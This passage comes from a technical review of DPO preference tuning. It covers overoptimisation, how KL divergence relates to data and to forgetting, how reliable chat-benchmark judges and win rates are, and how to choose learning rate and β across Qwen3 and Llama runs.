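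DPO has no separate reward model, but the policy itself implies a reward for every answer, and the training pairs determine that reward for only a tiny fraction of answers. As an extreme example, suppose a prompt has three answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. Starting from a uniform reference model, the loss is lowest whenever the policy makes the first two answers equally likely, even if it puts nearly all its probability on the third. Overoptimisation in DPO is the same drift towards unlabelled answers as in the earlier example.

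The implied reward may also explain why policy size mattered more in the DPO-type runs than in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, whereas in the DPO-type runs the 1-billion-parameter model declined much sooner than the larger ones. A bigger policy doesn't improve a separate, fixed reward model, but in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a bigger policy probably learns a better reward.

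Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the log-ratio could be explained by an answer's length. Length explained more in the smaller, weaker models and in runs that stayed closer to the reference model. Some of the early movement in a run may therefore be a shift towards longer answers.

### How far can the data take a policy?

If overoptimisation comes from limited preference data, more data should allow the model to move further from the reference model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026) work out how much further in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They assume the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Two limits then apply to the average gain in reward.

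1. A policy within the KL budget can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. The best choice of t turns this into σ√(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about the rest. On average, at most 2pM of those answers are relevant to the prompt. Even a policy that always picked the best of them would gain at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

The smaller limit applies, so the gain grows roughly as √min(K, log M). A KL budget well below log(pM) leaves information in the data unused, but raising it well above that level adds no further gain. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats per answer. If pM rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the ceiling on the gain rises by about 15%.

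To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling could reach, with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak and log M explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With larger proxies and noise-free labels, √log M was a better fit than log M. The experiments are therefore convincing evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but they are less convincing about the exact curve.

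The recommended budget needs more caution. These tests measured how the peak reward grows with data, while the rule for K comes from the theory, whose upper and lower bounds have different constants. The proof also assumes an ideal proxy that makes the best possible use of the data, so the formula levels off instead of falling and doesn't explain why real policies get worse. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, using only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. A DPO developer can use the logarithmic form from this work, but not a specific budget in nats.

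### What equal distances hide

KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed from the reference model, but not whether the change is good. The cautious policy moved 0.2 of probability from B to A and beats the reference model 56% of the time. A policy that moved the same amount from A to B would have the same divergence, 0.146, but would win 44% of the time.

A large change in behaviour can also produce only a small divergence. Suppose a model refuses half of all unsafe requests, and tuning makes it comply with every one while leaving the wording of its compliant answers unchanged. The divergence on those prompts is log 2, or 0.69 nats per answer, which is about 0.002 per token for answers of 300 tokens. A slight change of style in every sentence could easily produce a larger divergence. Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect. If the reference model writes something dangerous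 once in a million answers and the policy does so once in a thousand, the increase adds only about 0.006 nats to the divergence.

Gao and colleagues gave two reasons not to use KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised. A method can increase KL through changes that have nothing to do with the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. KL is more dependable within a single method, where their fitted curves matched the data well.

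KL divergence from the reference model is good for detecting runs that have stalled or drifted too far. When the loss stays near 0.69, the divergence shows whether the policy has stalled or is moving under a tiny β. If the divergence keeps climbing after reward accuracy on held-out pairs has stopped improving, the policy is still changing without fitting the judges' preferences any better. KL divergence also distinguishes runs with matching losses, such as Kruzhilov's two UltraFeedback runs.

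### Does KL predict forgetting?

Tuning can damage skills a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues propose that KL divergence predicts this forgetting. They measure KL(π_ref ‖ π) on prompts from the new task, so developers can compute it without knowing which old skills are at risk.

Most of their evidence comes from a small image classifier. They trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then tuned it further on the digits alone, counting any digit of the right parity (odd or even) as correct. Many different policies could therefore be perfectly accurate. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. A quadratic function of KL(π_ref ‖ π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. KL(π ‖ π_ref) explained 93%, so the direction made little difference.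 Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

Shenfeld and colleagues give good evidence that this correlation doesn't arise simply because both quantities grow during training. They calculated the labels that would make the classifier perfectly accurate with the least possible KL divergence, and trained on those. Supervised fine-tuning usually caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but with these labels it caused less.

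The link between KL and forgetting was weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, science questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six other benchmarks. KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. They attribute the weaker link to measurement noise, which may be right, but language models also have many more skills to lose than a classifier with two tasks.

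Later results are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the idea on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. More KL went with more forgetting on one data set, as predicted, but the correlation was often negative on the other. Each correlation used only six runs, too few for even a correlation of 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the negative results cast doubt on the idea without refuting it.

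Chen and colleagues also report that the link did not always hold in their experiments. They agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a general-knowledge test, supervised fine-tuning raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases, and they attribute the reduced forgetting to the policy training on its own answers. KL could still be the explanation, because a policy that trains on its own answers tends to stay close to its starting point even without a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no penalty either.

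Theory gives only a weak guarantee. *RL Forgets!* proves that if rewards lie between 0 and B, the average reward on an earlier task can change by at most B√(KL/2), where KL is the per-answer divergence. At 2 nats this limit equals B, the largest change possible, so it rules nothing out, and many preference-tuned models are well past 2 nats. The proof also uses the divergence on prompts from the *earlier* task, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measure it on prompts from the new task. Nobody has proved that the new task's prompts are enough. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) builds a theory of forgetting on the relationship between this divergence and forgetting, which it lists as an assumption.

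Little of this evidence concerns preference tuning. In the closest test, Shenfeld and colleagues compared training methods on science questions, including a version of SimPO trained on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers. At the same accuracy, SimPO moved further from the starting model and forgot more than the reinforcement learning methods did, much like supervised fine-tuning. DPO also trains on fixed answers, so it may well behave the same way, but the comparison did not include it.

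## What do downstream tests measure, and how reliable are they?

Papers on preference tuning mostly report two kinds of downstream test. In chat tests, a judge model compares or grades the policy's answers. In fixed tests, a program checks the policy's answers against known solutions or rules.

### How a win rate is made

A typical win rate takes six steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, usually a few hundred.
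2. Have the tuned policy write one answer to each. Sampling temperature and length limits affect the answers, so they should match between runs.
3. Take a second answer to each prompt from a comparator, such as a well-known model or the model that tuning started from.
4. Show the prompt and both answers to a judge, usually a strong language model, and ask which is better.
5. Allow for the order of the answers, because judges tend to favour one position. Testers either randomise the order or run each comparison twice, once in each order.
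6. Count a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0, and average over the prompts.

Suppose a judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. The policy wins both times on 48 of 100 prompts and loses both times on 32, and on the other 20 the judge picks whichever answer comes first. Counting those 20 as ties gives a win rate of 58%, and dropping them gives 60%. With only one order, the win rate is 68% if the policy's answer always comes first and 48% if it always comes second. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* always put the tuned policy's answer first on one of its tests, MT-Bench. This matters little for ranking runs, but it makes a win rate slightly above 50% weak evidence that tuning helped.

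The choice of comparison model matters just as much, because a 60% win rate is a modest improvement when the opponent is the supervised starting model but a large one when it is a much stronger model.

### The main chat tests

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 fairly simple instructions. GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers and also judges the comparisons. The score uses the judge's probability of preferring the policy's answer, so a narrow preference might count as 0.55 instead of 1 (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*).

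Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 prompts from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The judge model writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares two models' answers on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped. A newer version has 750 prompts.

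*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In the original version, an LLM judge can grade each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's answer. Some later studies use the same questions to compute win rates.

Elo ratings put many models on one scale. Software fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons and multiplies each model's estimated strength by 400/log 10. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected win rate is

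1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, DPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's rating by 176 points, which implies a 73% win rate against the model before DPO. Elo ratings depend less on any one comparator, but they can't be compared across different judges or pools of opponents. A single rating per model also can't represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

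### What fixed tests can detect

IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. GSM8K has 1,319 school maths problems, and a program compares the model's final number with the correct one. HellaSwag has 10,042 unfinished descriptions of everyday situations, each with four possible endings. The score is the share of items on which the model gives the right ending the highest probability, usually after adjusting for length, so the model doesn't need to generate any text.

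| Test | Items | What it is most likely to detect after preference tuning | Standard error at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | Changes in helpfulness, tone and presentation | 1.8 points |
| Arena-Hard (first version) | 500 | The same, on harder and more technical requests | 2.2 points |
| MT-Bench, as a win rate | 80 | Changes in handling follow-up questions | 5.6 points |
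| IFEval | 541 | Better or worse obedience to explicit instructions | 2.1 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Gains or losses in multi-step reasoning | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | Damage to the underlying language model | 0.5 points |

A policy can become much more pleasant to use without any change in its HellaSwag score. Under strict grading, a GSM8K score can also fall because the policy has started to present its answers differently, even if its arithmetic is as good as before. Reading a few of the failed answers usually shows whether presentation or arithmetic caused the drop.

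### How large does a gap have to be?

A different set of prompts would give a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score p on n independent prompts as √(p(1 − p)/n). A 50% win rate on 805 prompts therefore has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points (√(0.25/805)) and a 95% confidence interval from 46.5% to 53.5%. The true error is somewhat smaller when verdicts are fractional, as in AlpacaEval 2.

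If two policies' scores each have an independent error of 1.8 points, their difference has an error of 2.5 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 4 points. Comparing the policies prompt by prompt is more precise, as it is for losses. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the error of the difference falls to 1.8 points, and a gap of about 3.5 points becomes statistically significant. That correlation seems realistic, because *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests, the paired error of a difference is about the same as the error of a single model's score.

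Even with pairing, 805 prompts are too few to rank close runs. Detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80% probability would take about 2,200 prompts, and detecting 1 point would take about 20,000. Miller gives 969 questions for 3 points, but his example assumes that the models' answers involve no randomness.

That randomness is often the larger part of the noise, according to Wang, and testers can reduce it by sampling several answers to each question. They can also average scores over several saved checkpoints. In one example, Wang compared two training runs from the same starting point on 500 software tasks. With one answer per task, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's score over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. This method compares stretches of training, so it can't identify the best single checkpoint.

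Wang also warns against trusting a smooth curve of test scores. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so the curve's fluctuations don't reflect the error from the choice of questions. One run can score higher than another throughout training and still score lower on a new set of prompts.

Picking the highest-scoring run from many makes the problem worse. If ten policies are equally good and each score has an independent error of 1.8 points, the highest score will be about 2.7 points too high on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends both correcting for the number of comparisons and pairing by question.

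The formula also leaves out several sources of error:

- Training again with another random seed gives a different policy. If seeds move the win rate by 1.5 points, the error of a paired difference rises from 1.8 to about 2.8 points.
- Related questions carry less information than independent ones. Arena-Hard's 1,000 judgements come from only 500 prompts, so treating them as independent would understate the error. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled it.
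- The judge and its instructions add variation too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical published standard errors are 40% to 60% too small.

### Do judges agree with people?

The best-known evidence is encouraging but dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Those comparisons included models as far apart in quality as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant. When two models were close in quality, GPT-4's agreement with people fell to about 70%.

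In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 20 recent and much more closely matched models. They measured agreement with human voters using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Ten judge set-ups scored between 0.08 and 0.17. If there were only two verdicts and both were equally common, a kappa of 0.17 would mean agreement on 58.5% of comparisons.

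People did little better than this poor result. When the researchers labelled 200 comparisons themselves, their agreement with the original voters was only 0.2. Most of the disagreement probably arises because the answers are close in quality and people's tastes differ. Two checkpoints from the same tuning run are likely to be closely matched, as these models are, unlike the mismatched models of 2023.

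Random errors by the judge pull a win rate towards 50%. If a policy's answers are truly better on 60% of prompts and the judge is wrong 30% of the time, the measured win rate is 54%. More prompts can make up for this, but not for errors that consistently favour one policy.

Position bias is the easiest of these to fix. Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of answers that one model had written to the same question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and in 30% of cases it favoured whichever answer came first. These pairs were unusually hard to rank, so the bias is smaller on ordinary pairs. Judging each pair in both orders, or randomising the order, cancels the bias on average.

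Self-preference is harder to establish. In the same study, GPT-4 and Claude v1 gave themselves win rates 10 and 25 points higher, respectively, than people did, but the researchers considered their data too limited to prove a bias. Dubois and colleagues later had three models judge the same answers. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 32.7% and 28.2% from the other two judges. But it also rated the other models higher than those judges did, and all three judges ranked the five models in the same order.

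Preference tuning makes judge bias a greater concern. GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraFeedback, so a policy tuned on that data and then judged by GPT-4 may score well partly because it has learned GPT-4's preferences. Using a judge from another company is a sensible check. Li and colleagues found that combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human rankings slightly better than either did alone, though combining judges can't remove a bias they share.

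### Length, style and gaming

Judges' preference for long answers has had the largest measured effect. Dubois and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself on AlpacaEval 2, changing only an instruction about how much to write:

| Instruction | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be as concise as possible | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

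The length-controlled figures come from a regression that estimates how often the policy would win if its answers were as long as the comparator's. The regression models the probability of a win as

σ(strength + φ · tanh(L/s) + prompt effect),

where L is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how much the judge rewards length. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. Once the software has fitted the regression, it sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted wins over all prompts. For example, if a policy is exactly as strong as the comparator and φ = 1, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 68% of the time before the correction and 50% after it.

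The correction works well against padding. It corrects less fully for brevity, since GPT-4 Turbo still loses 8 points when told to be concise, although some of that loss may be fair if the short answers left out something useful. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

Controlling for length can also open a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's weaker answers down to a few characters so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate rose to 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects, now part of the method, reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

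*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that when nearly all of a policy's answers are longer than the comparator's, the regression has almost no short answers to fit and must extrapolate. DPO often lengthens answers, especially with a small β, so the average length is worth checking before trusting the corrected score.

Arena-Hard has a similar correction that also covers headings, bold text and lists. Li and colleagues tested it by telling Llama 3.1 70B to write in different styles. Asking for more detail raised the model's uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its corrected score from 41.7 to 39.8. Asking for more formatting barely changed the uncorrected score but lowered the corrected one by 6.8 points. Either the formatted answers were worse in substance or the correction was too strong. A regression can't separate these explanations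 when style and quality change together. Such corrections also don't adjust for features that nobody thought to include, like flattery or a confident tone.

### Better chat scores, lost abilities

A chat score can rise while the policy gets worse at something that few of the prompts test. Suppose 5% of the prompts are maths problems and tuning lowers the policy's win rate on them by 40 points. That lowers the overall win rate by only 2 points, which a 3-point gain on the other prompts more than offsets.

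Judges can also miss errors in the answers they compare. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten maths questions in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, or 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. On *JudgeBench* (2024), where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, the later GPT-4o chose correctly in only 56.6% of pairs when using Arena-Hard's instructions. Guessing would give 50%. Current models are much better at maths, but this weakness still affects older scores and tests that use older judges.

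OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study provided early evidence that preference tuning can reduce accuracy on benchmarks. Human raters preferred the largest tuned model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, but reinforcement learning had lowered scores on several benchmarks, including HellaSwag, two reading comprehension tests and translation from French. Mixing pretraining text into the training updates reduced these drops but did not eliminate all of them.

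Chat tests can also miss large differences in knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained two versions of Vicuna-7B, one on 4.8 million tokens of conversation and the other on 370 million. The two models scored almost the same on MT-Bench, at 5.95 and 6.00, but 37.3% and 47.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. This was supervised training, but the chat test would also miss such differences after preference tuning. This helps explain why the DPO settings that score best on chat tests can differ from those that score best on fixed tests.

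Calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A win rate barely measures calibration, because the judge sees only the text and not the model's probabilities. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy on part of MMLU rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

A standard win rate doesn't measure diversity because the policy writes only one answer to each prompt, and measuring diversity requires several. A policy that gives the same good answer every time can beat one that gives ten different good answers and an occasional poor one. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback did better on new inputs than models trained with supervised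 fine-tuning, but gave much less varied answers.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so a lower value means the text is more predictable to the model. Some studies measure the tuned policy's perplexity on fixed reference answers. This measure can be misleading after preference tuning, because DPO often makes even the chosen answers less probable. In the invented pair from earlier, the log-probability of the 25-token chosen answer falls from −50 to −51, so its perplexity rises from 7.4 to 7.7, even though its lead over the rejected answer grows.

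Others measure how predictable the policy's own answers are to a language model. Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to rewrite intensive-care nursing notes. Perplexity fell from 15.3 to 14.0, and clinical experts' ratings for accuracy rose from 65 to 80 out of 100. The two measures agreed here, but perplexity did not establish that the notes were accurate. In one example, the tuned model wrote that a patient's oxygen setting had come down from 60%, a figure that appears nowhere in the original note. Perplexity measures only predictability, so a fluent sentence like this can score well despite the unsupported figure, and a policy that repeated one word endlessly could score even better.

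### What the tests cost

Judging has become cheap. In 2024, Li and colleagues put the cost per model at about $20 for Arena-Hard and $10 for AlpacaEval 2. In Lushtaku and colleagues' 2026 comparison, Gemma 4 31B, an open model, agreed with human voters as well as any other judge did and cost $0.25 per 1,000 judgements. Another advantage of an open judge is that nobody can change or withdraw it. Companies have retired several of the closed models that older scores depend on, so nobody can reproduce those scores exactly.

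Generating the answers still takes a lot of computation. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, evaluation used 3,395 GPU-hours, or 29% of the total for training and evaluation. For the 4-billion-parameter model, evaluation took about 3.7 GPU-hours per checkpoint for eleven tests, with two judges for the chat tests. Computing the validation loss on 1,300 pairs means scoring 2,600 answers with both the policy and the reference model, at most 21 million tokens. That would take one H100 GPU roughly seven minutes, about a thirtieth of the time for the eleven tests. A single chat test takes much less computation than the full set, so a developer can run the other tests only on the finalists.

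## Which measure best picks the training settings?

On the evidence so far, a developer who wants a better chat assistant should choose the learning rate and β with the best average score across several chat tests. Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss has worked about as well as choosing at random. Most of this evidence comes from *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, which used 11,849 GPU-hours to train and test models at many settings.

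Training settings are worth choosing carefully. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best and worst settings in one grid produced models 295 Elo points apart, which implies the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. That gap is larger than DPO's 176-point gain over the supervised model, and the worst settings left the model weaker than before tuning. Ahrabian and colleagues also report that many of their DPO runs failed to improve on the supervised model.

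### How the comparison worked

The researchers tuned five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 258,622 preference pairs. They trained every size at the same nine settings, which combined learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 millionths with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then added settings in the range that looked promising for each size, making 70 runs. They also tuned three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, at only the nine shared settings.

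Each tuned model took eleven tests. The four chat tests were AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating. The seven fixed tests were GSM8K, HellaSwag, IFEval, ARC-Challenge and GPQA (science questions), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

These tests have different scales, so the researchers standardised the scores. For each test, they subtracted the average over all runs of the same model size and divided by the standard deviation. They then averaged the results to give each run a chat score, a fixed-test score and an overall score. The overall score weights all eleven tests equally, so the fixed tests make up about 64% of it.

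They judged each way of choosing settings by its normalised regret and its rank correlation with these scores. Here is an invented example with four runs:

| Run | Validation loss | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 60 |
| B | 0.52 | 70 |
| C | 0.55 | 66 |
| D | 0.60 | 50 |

Normalised regret is the gap between the best run and the chosen run, divided by the gap between the best run and the worst. Run A has the lowest loss, so choosing by loss gives a regret of (70 − 60)/(70 − 50) = 0.5. The regret would be 0 for B, the best run, and 1 for D, the worst.

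Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orderings. The order is A, B, C, D by loss and B, C, A, D by quality. The runs' positions differ by 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 6. With four runs, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 6/(4 × 15) = 0.4. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders about 0, and reversed orders −1. Regret depends only on the run a measure puts first, so a measure can correlate positively with quality and still select a mediocre run.

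### Validation loss

Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.50 on the fixed tests, 0.62 on the chat tests and 0.53 overall. If scores were spread evenly between the best and the worst, a random choice would have an expected regret of 0.5. The lowest-loss run was not close to the best at any of the five sizes.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it had the worst chat score. That result is shaky because a second judge model ranked the runs at that size very differently. But leaving that size out lowers the average chat regret only to about 0.5, which is still no better than chance.

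Pooled across sizes, the rank correlation between lower loss and better scores was 0.10 for the fixed tests, 0.18 for the chat tests and 0.14 overall. With 70 runs, the standard error is about 0.12, so these results are consistent with a weak relationship but not a strong one. Giving the chat and fixed tests equal total weight hardly changed the result, with a regret of 0.57 and a correlation of 0.16.

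The next table shows correlations with the overall score. It lists the equal-β correlations given earlier beside those for all runs and those for reward accuracy on the training pairs.

| Qwen3 size | Loss, all runs | Loss, equal β | Reward accuracy, equal β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

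Comparing only runs with the same β helped a lot for the largest model, a little for the 8-billion-parameter model, and not at all for the other three. However, each β had only three to seven learning rates. The dependence on β may therefore hide a real relationship in some cases, but it doesn't fully explain the results.

Reward accuracy ranked the runs almost perfectly at the two smallest model sizes but failed at the other three. A likely reason is that the small models did best near the top of the range of learning rates. Higher learning rates also tend to make a policy fit its training pairs better, so reward accuracy would look like an excellent guide when more aggressive training helps. The larger models did best at lower learning rates, where fitting the pairs more closely no longer meant better answers. If this is right, high reward accuracy mostly reflects how aggressive the training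 was.

### Do other tests predict better?

A fair comparison should also include how well one test predicts another. The next table gives average rank correlations between pairs of tests, and between validation loss and individual tests.

| Qwen3 size | Two chat tests | Loss and a chat test | Two fixed tests | Loss and a fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.18 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
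| 4B | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.63 | 0.47 | −0.10 | −0.08 |

At every size, another chat test is clearly a better guide to chat quality than the loss is. For the fixed tests, the loss is about as good a guide as another fixed test, and neither is much use. A developer who picked settings by GSM8K alone could easily end up with poor settings for HellaSwag.

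Noise alone doesn't seem to explain such low correlations, even though some tests are small (GPQA, for example, has only 198 questions). If noise were the only cause, the correlations for different pairs of fixed tests would cluster around zero with a standard deviation of roughly 0.25 to 0.33. The actual standard deviations were between 0.37 and 0.64, and some pairs had strongly negative correlations. Some settings therefore seem to improve one ability at the expense of another. The researchers reach the same view and don't treat the disagreement as a fault in the tests.

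The pattern also appeared when they tuned the Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback. In the Llama experiments, it held for the two smaller models, but at 8 billion parameters AlpacaEval 2 ranked the settings differently from the other three chat tests. Its correlations with those tests were between −0.42 and −0.17, while the three tests' correlations with each other were at least 0.87. The researchers suggest that the cause may be AlpacaEval's judge, which answers with a single token and gives no reasons. Length could be another cause, since only AlpacaEval's score was corrected for it.

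The chat tests' consistency doesn't prove that they measure quality. The same judge model produced all four scores, so a bias toward a certain style would also make them agree. To test this, the researchers had Gemma 4 31B judge the same answers as their main judge, a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters. Across the nine shared settings, the two judges' chat scores had rank correlations of 0.90, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95 for the four larger models. For the smallest model, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its answers differed too little for the judges to tell them apart.

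Averaging several tests mattered at 14 billion parameters, where the correlation between the judges was 0.95 for average chat scores but only 0.45 for MT-Bench rankings. High agreement makes it unlikely that one judge's quirks explain the results, but the judges could still share a bias.

### Chat tests and fixed tests select different settings

The best settings depend on which score the developer wants to raise. Each cell below gives a learning rate in millionths, followed by β. An asterisk marks a learning rate at the edge of the range tested for that size.

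| Qwen3 size | Best overall score | Best chat score | Best fixed-test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 8*, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8*, 0.01 | 4, 0.02 | 8*, 0.01 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 0.4*, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 0.4*, 0.01 | 4*, 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.4, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4*, 0.02 |

For the two largest models, the learning rate that gave the best fixed-test score was ten times the one that gave the best chat score. No measure can pick the best settings for both, so the developer has to decide how much each score matters. An overall average implicitly weights the two by the number of tests of each kind.

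Only one of the 15 winners lies strictly inside the tested range for both settings. In 12 cases β was 0.01, the lowest value tried, so smaller values might have done better. The table shows only the best settings within the grid, and the true optimum could be well outside it.

Each setting also had only one training run. A gap of 295 Elo points is too large to be luck, but another random seed could easily reverse the order of two neighbouring settings. This noise also pulls correlations towards zero, so every predictor looks somewhat worse than it is.

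### When validation loss did better

The most favourable evidence for validation loss comes from the search mentioned earlier for the lowest validation loss, which the same researchers ran before the main grids. For each Qwen3 size, an algorithm proposed 20 settings one after another. The researchers then tested the resulting models and got complete results for 93 of the 100 runs.

This time, lower loss went with better fixed-test scores. The rank correlation, averaged over the five model sizes, was 0.67 for the fixed tests and 0.54 overall, but only 0.16 for the chat tests. Choosing the lowest-loss run gave an average regret of 0.16 on the fixed tests, 0.21 overall and 0.39 on the chat tests. For the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models, the lowest-loss run had the best fixed-test score. But for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it ranked 16th of 18 on the chat tests.

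The low regrets make the loss look slightly more useful than it is. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the lowest-loss run had an overall regret of 0.11 but ranked eighth of 16, so about half the runs would have been at least as good a choice. These searches also covered a much wider range, with β up to 1, compared with at most 0.08 in the main grids. A wider range probably includes more runs that went clearly wrong, and the loss is better for detecting those than for choosing among reasonable settings.

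It is also hard to know in advance which tests the loss will predict. In the main grids, the loss was more closely related to the chat tests than to the fixed ones, but in these searches it was more closely related to the fixed tests. This may be partly because the two sets of runs started from different supervised models.

### Can developers copy settings from another model?

Reusing settings that worked elsewhere takes less compute than any search. The chat rankings of the nine shared settings were similar for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, with a correlation of 0.70. The three larger models also had similar rankings to one another, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.82. Every correlation between the two groups was negative.

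Copying settings between models of similar size didn't always work well. The setting with the best overall score for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was almost the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model, with a regret of 0.997, but had a regret of only 0.29 at 8 billion parameters. There is no obvious reason for the 4-billion-parameter model to differ so much from both the smaller and the larger model, so luck in individual runs may explain part of the gap. Copying from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 4-billion-parameter one worked well, with a regret of 0.03.

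Rankings of the settings could also differ between models of similar size from different families. The rankings for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama models had a correlation of −0.40. With nine settings, a correlation must reach about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant, so this doesn't establish that the rankings are opposite, but it does make copying settings from one family to another look risky.

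Changing the preference data caused even larger failures. The researchers took the best of the nine settings on their main data set and used it for UltraFeedback. The regret, from the smallest model to the largest, was 0.00, 0.25, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.00. For the two largest models, the best setting on the main data set was therefore the worst on UltraFeedback.

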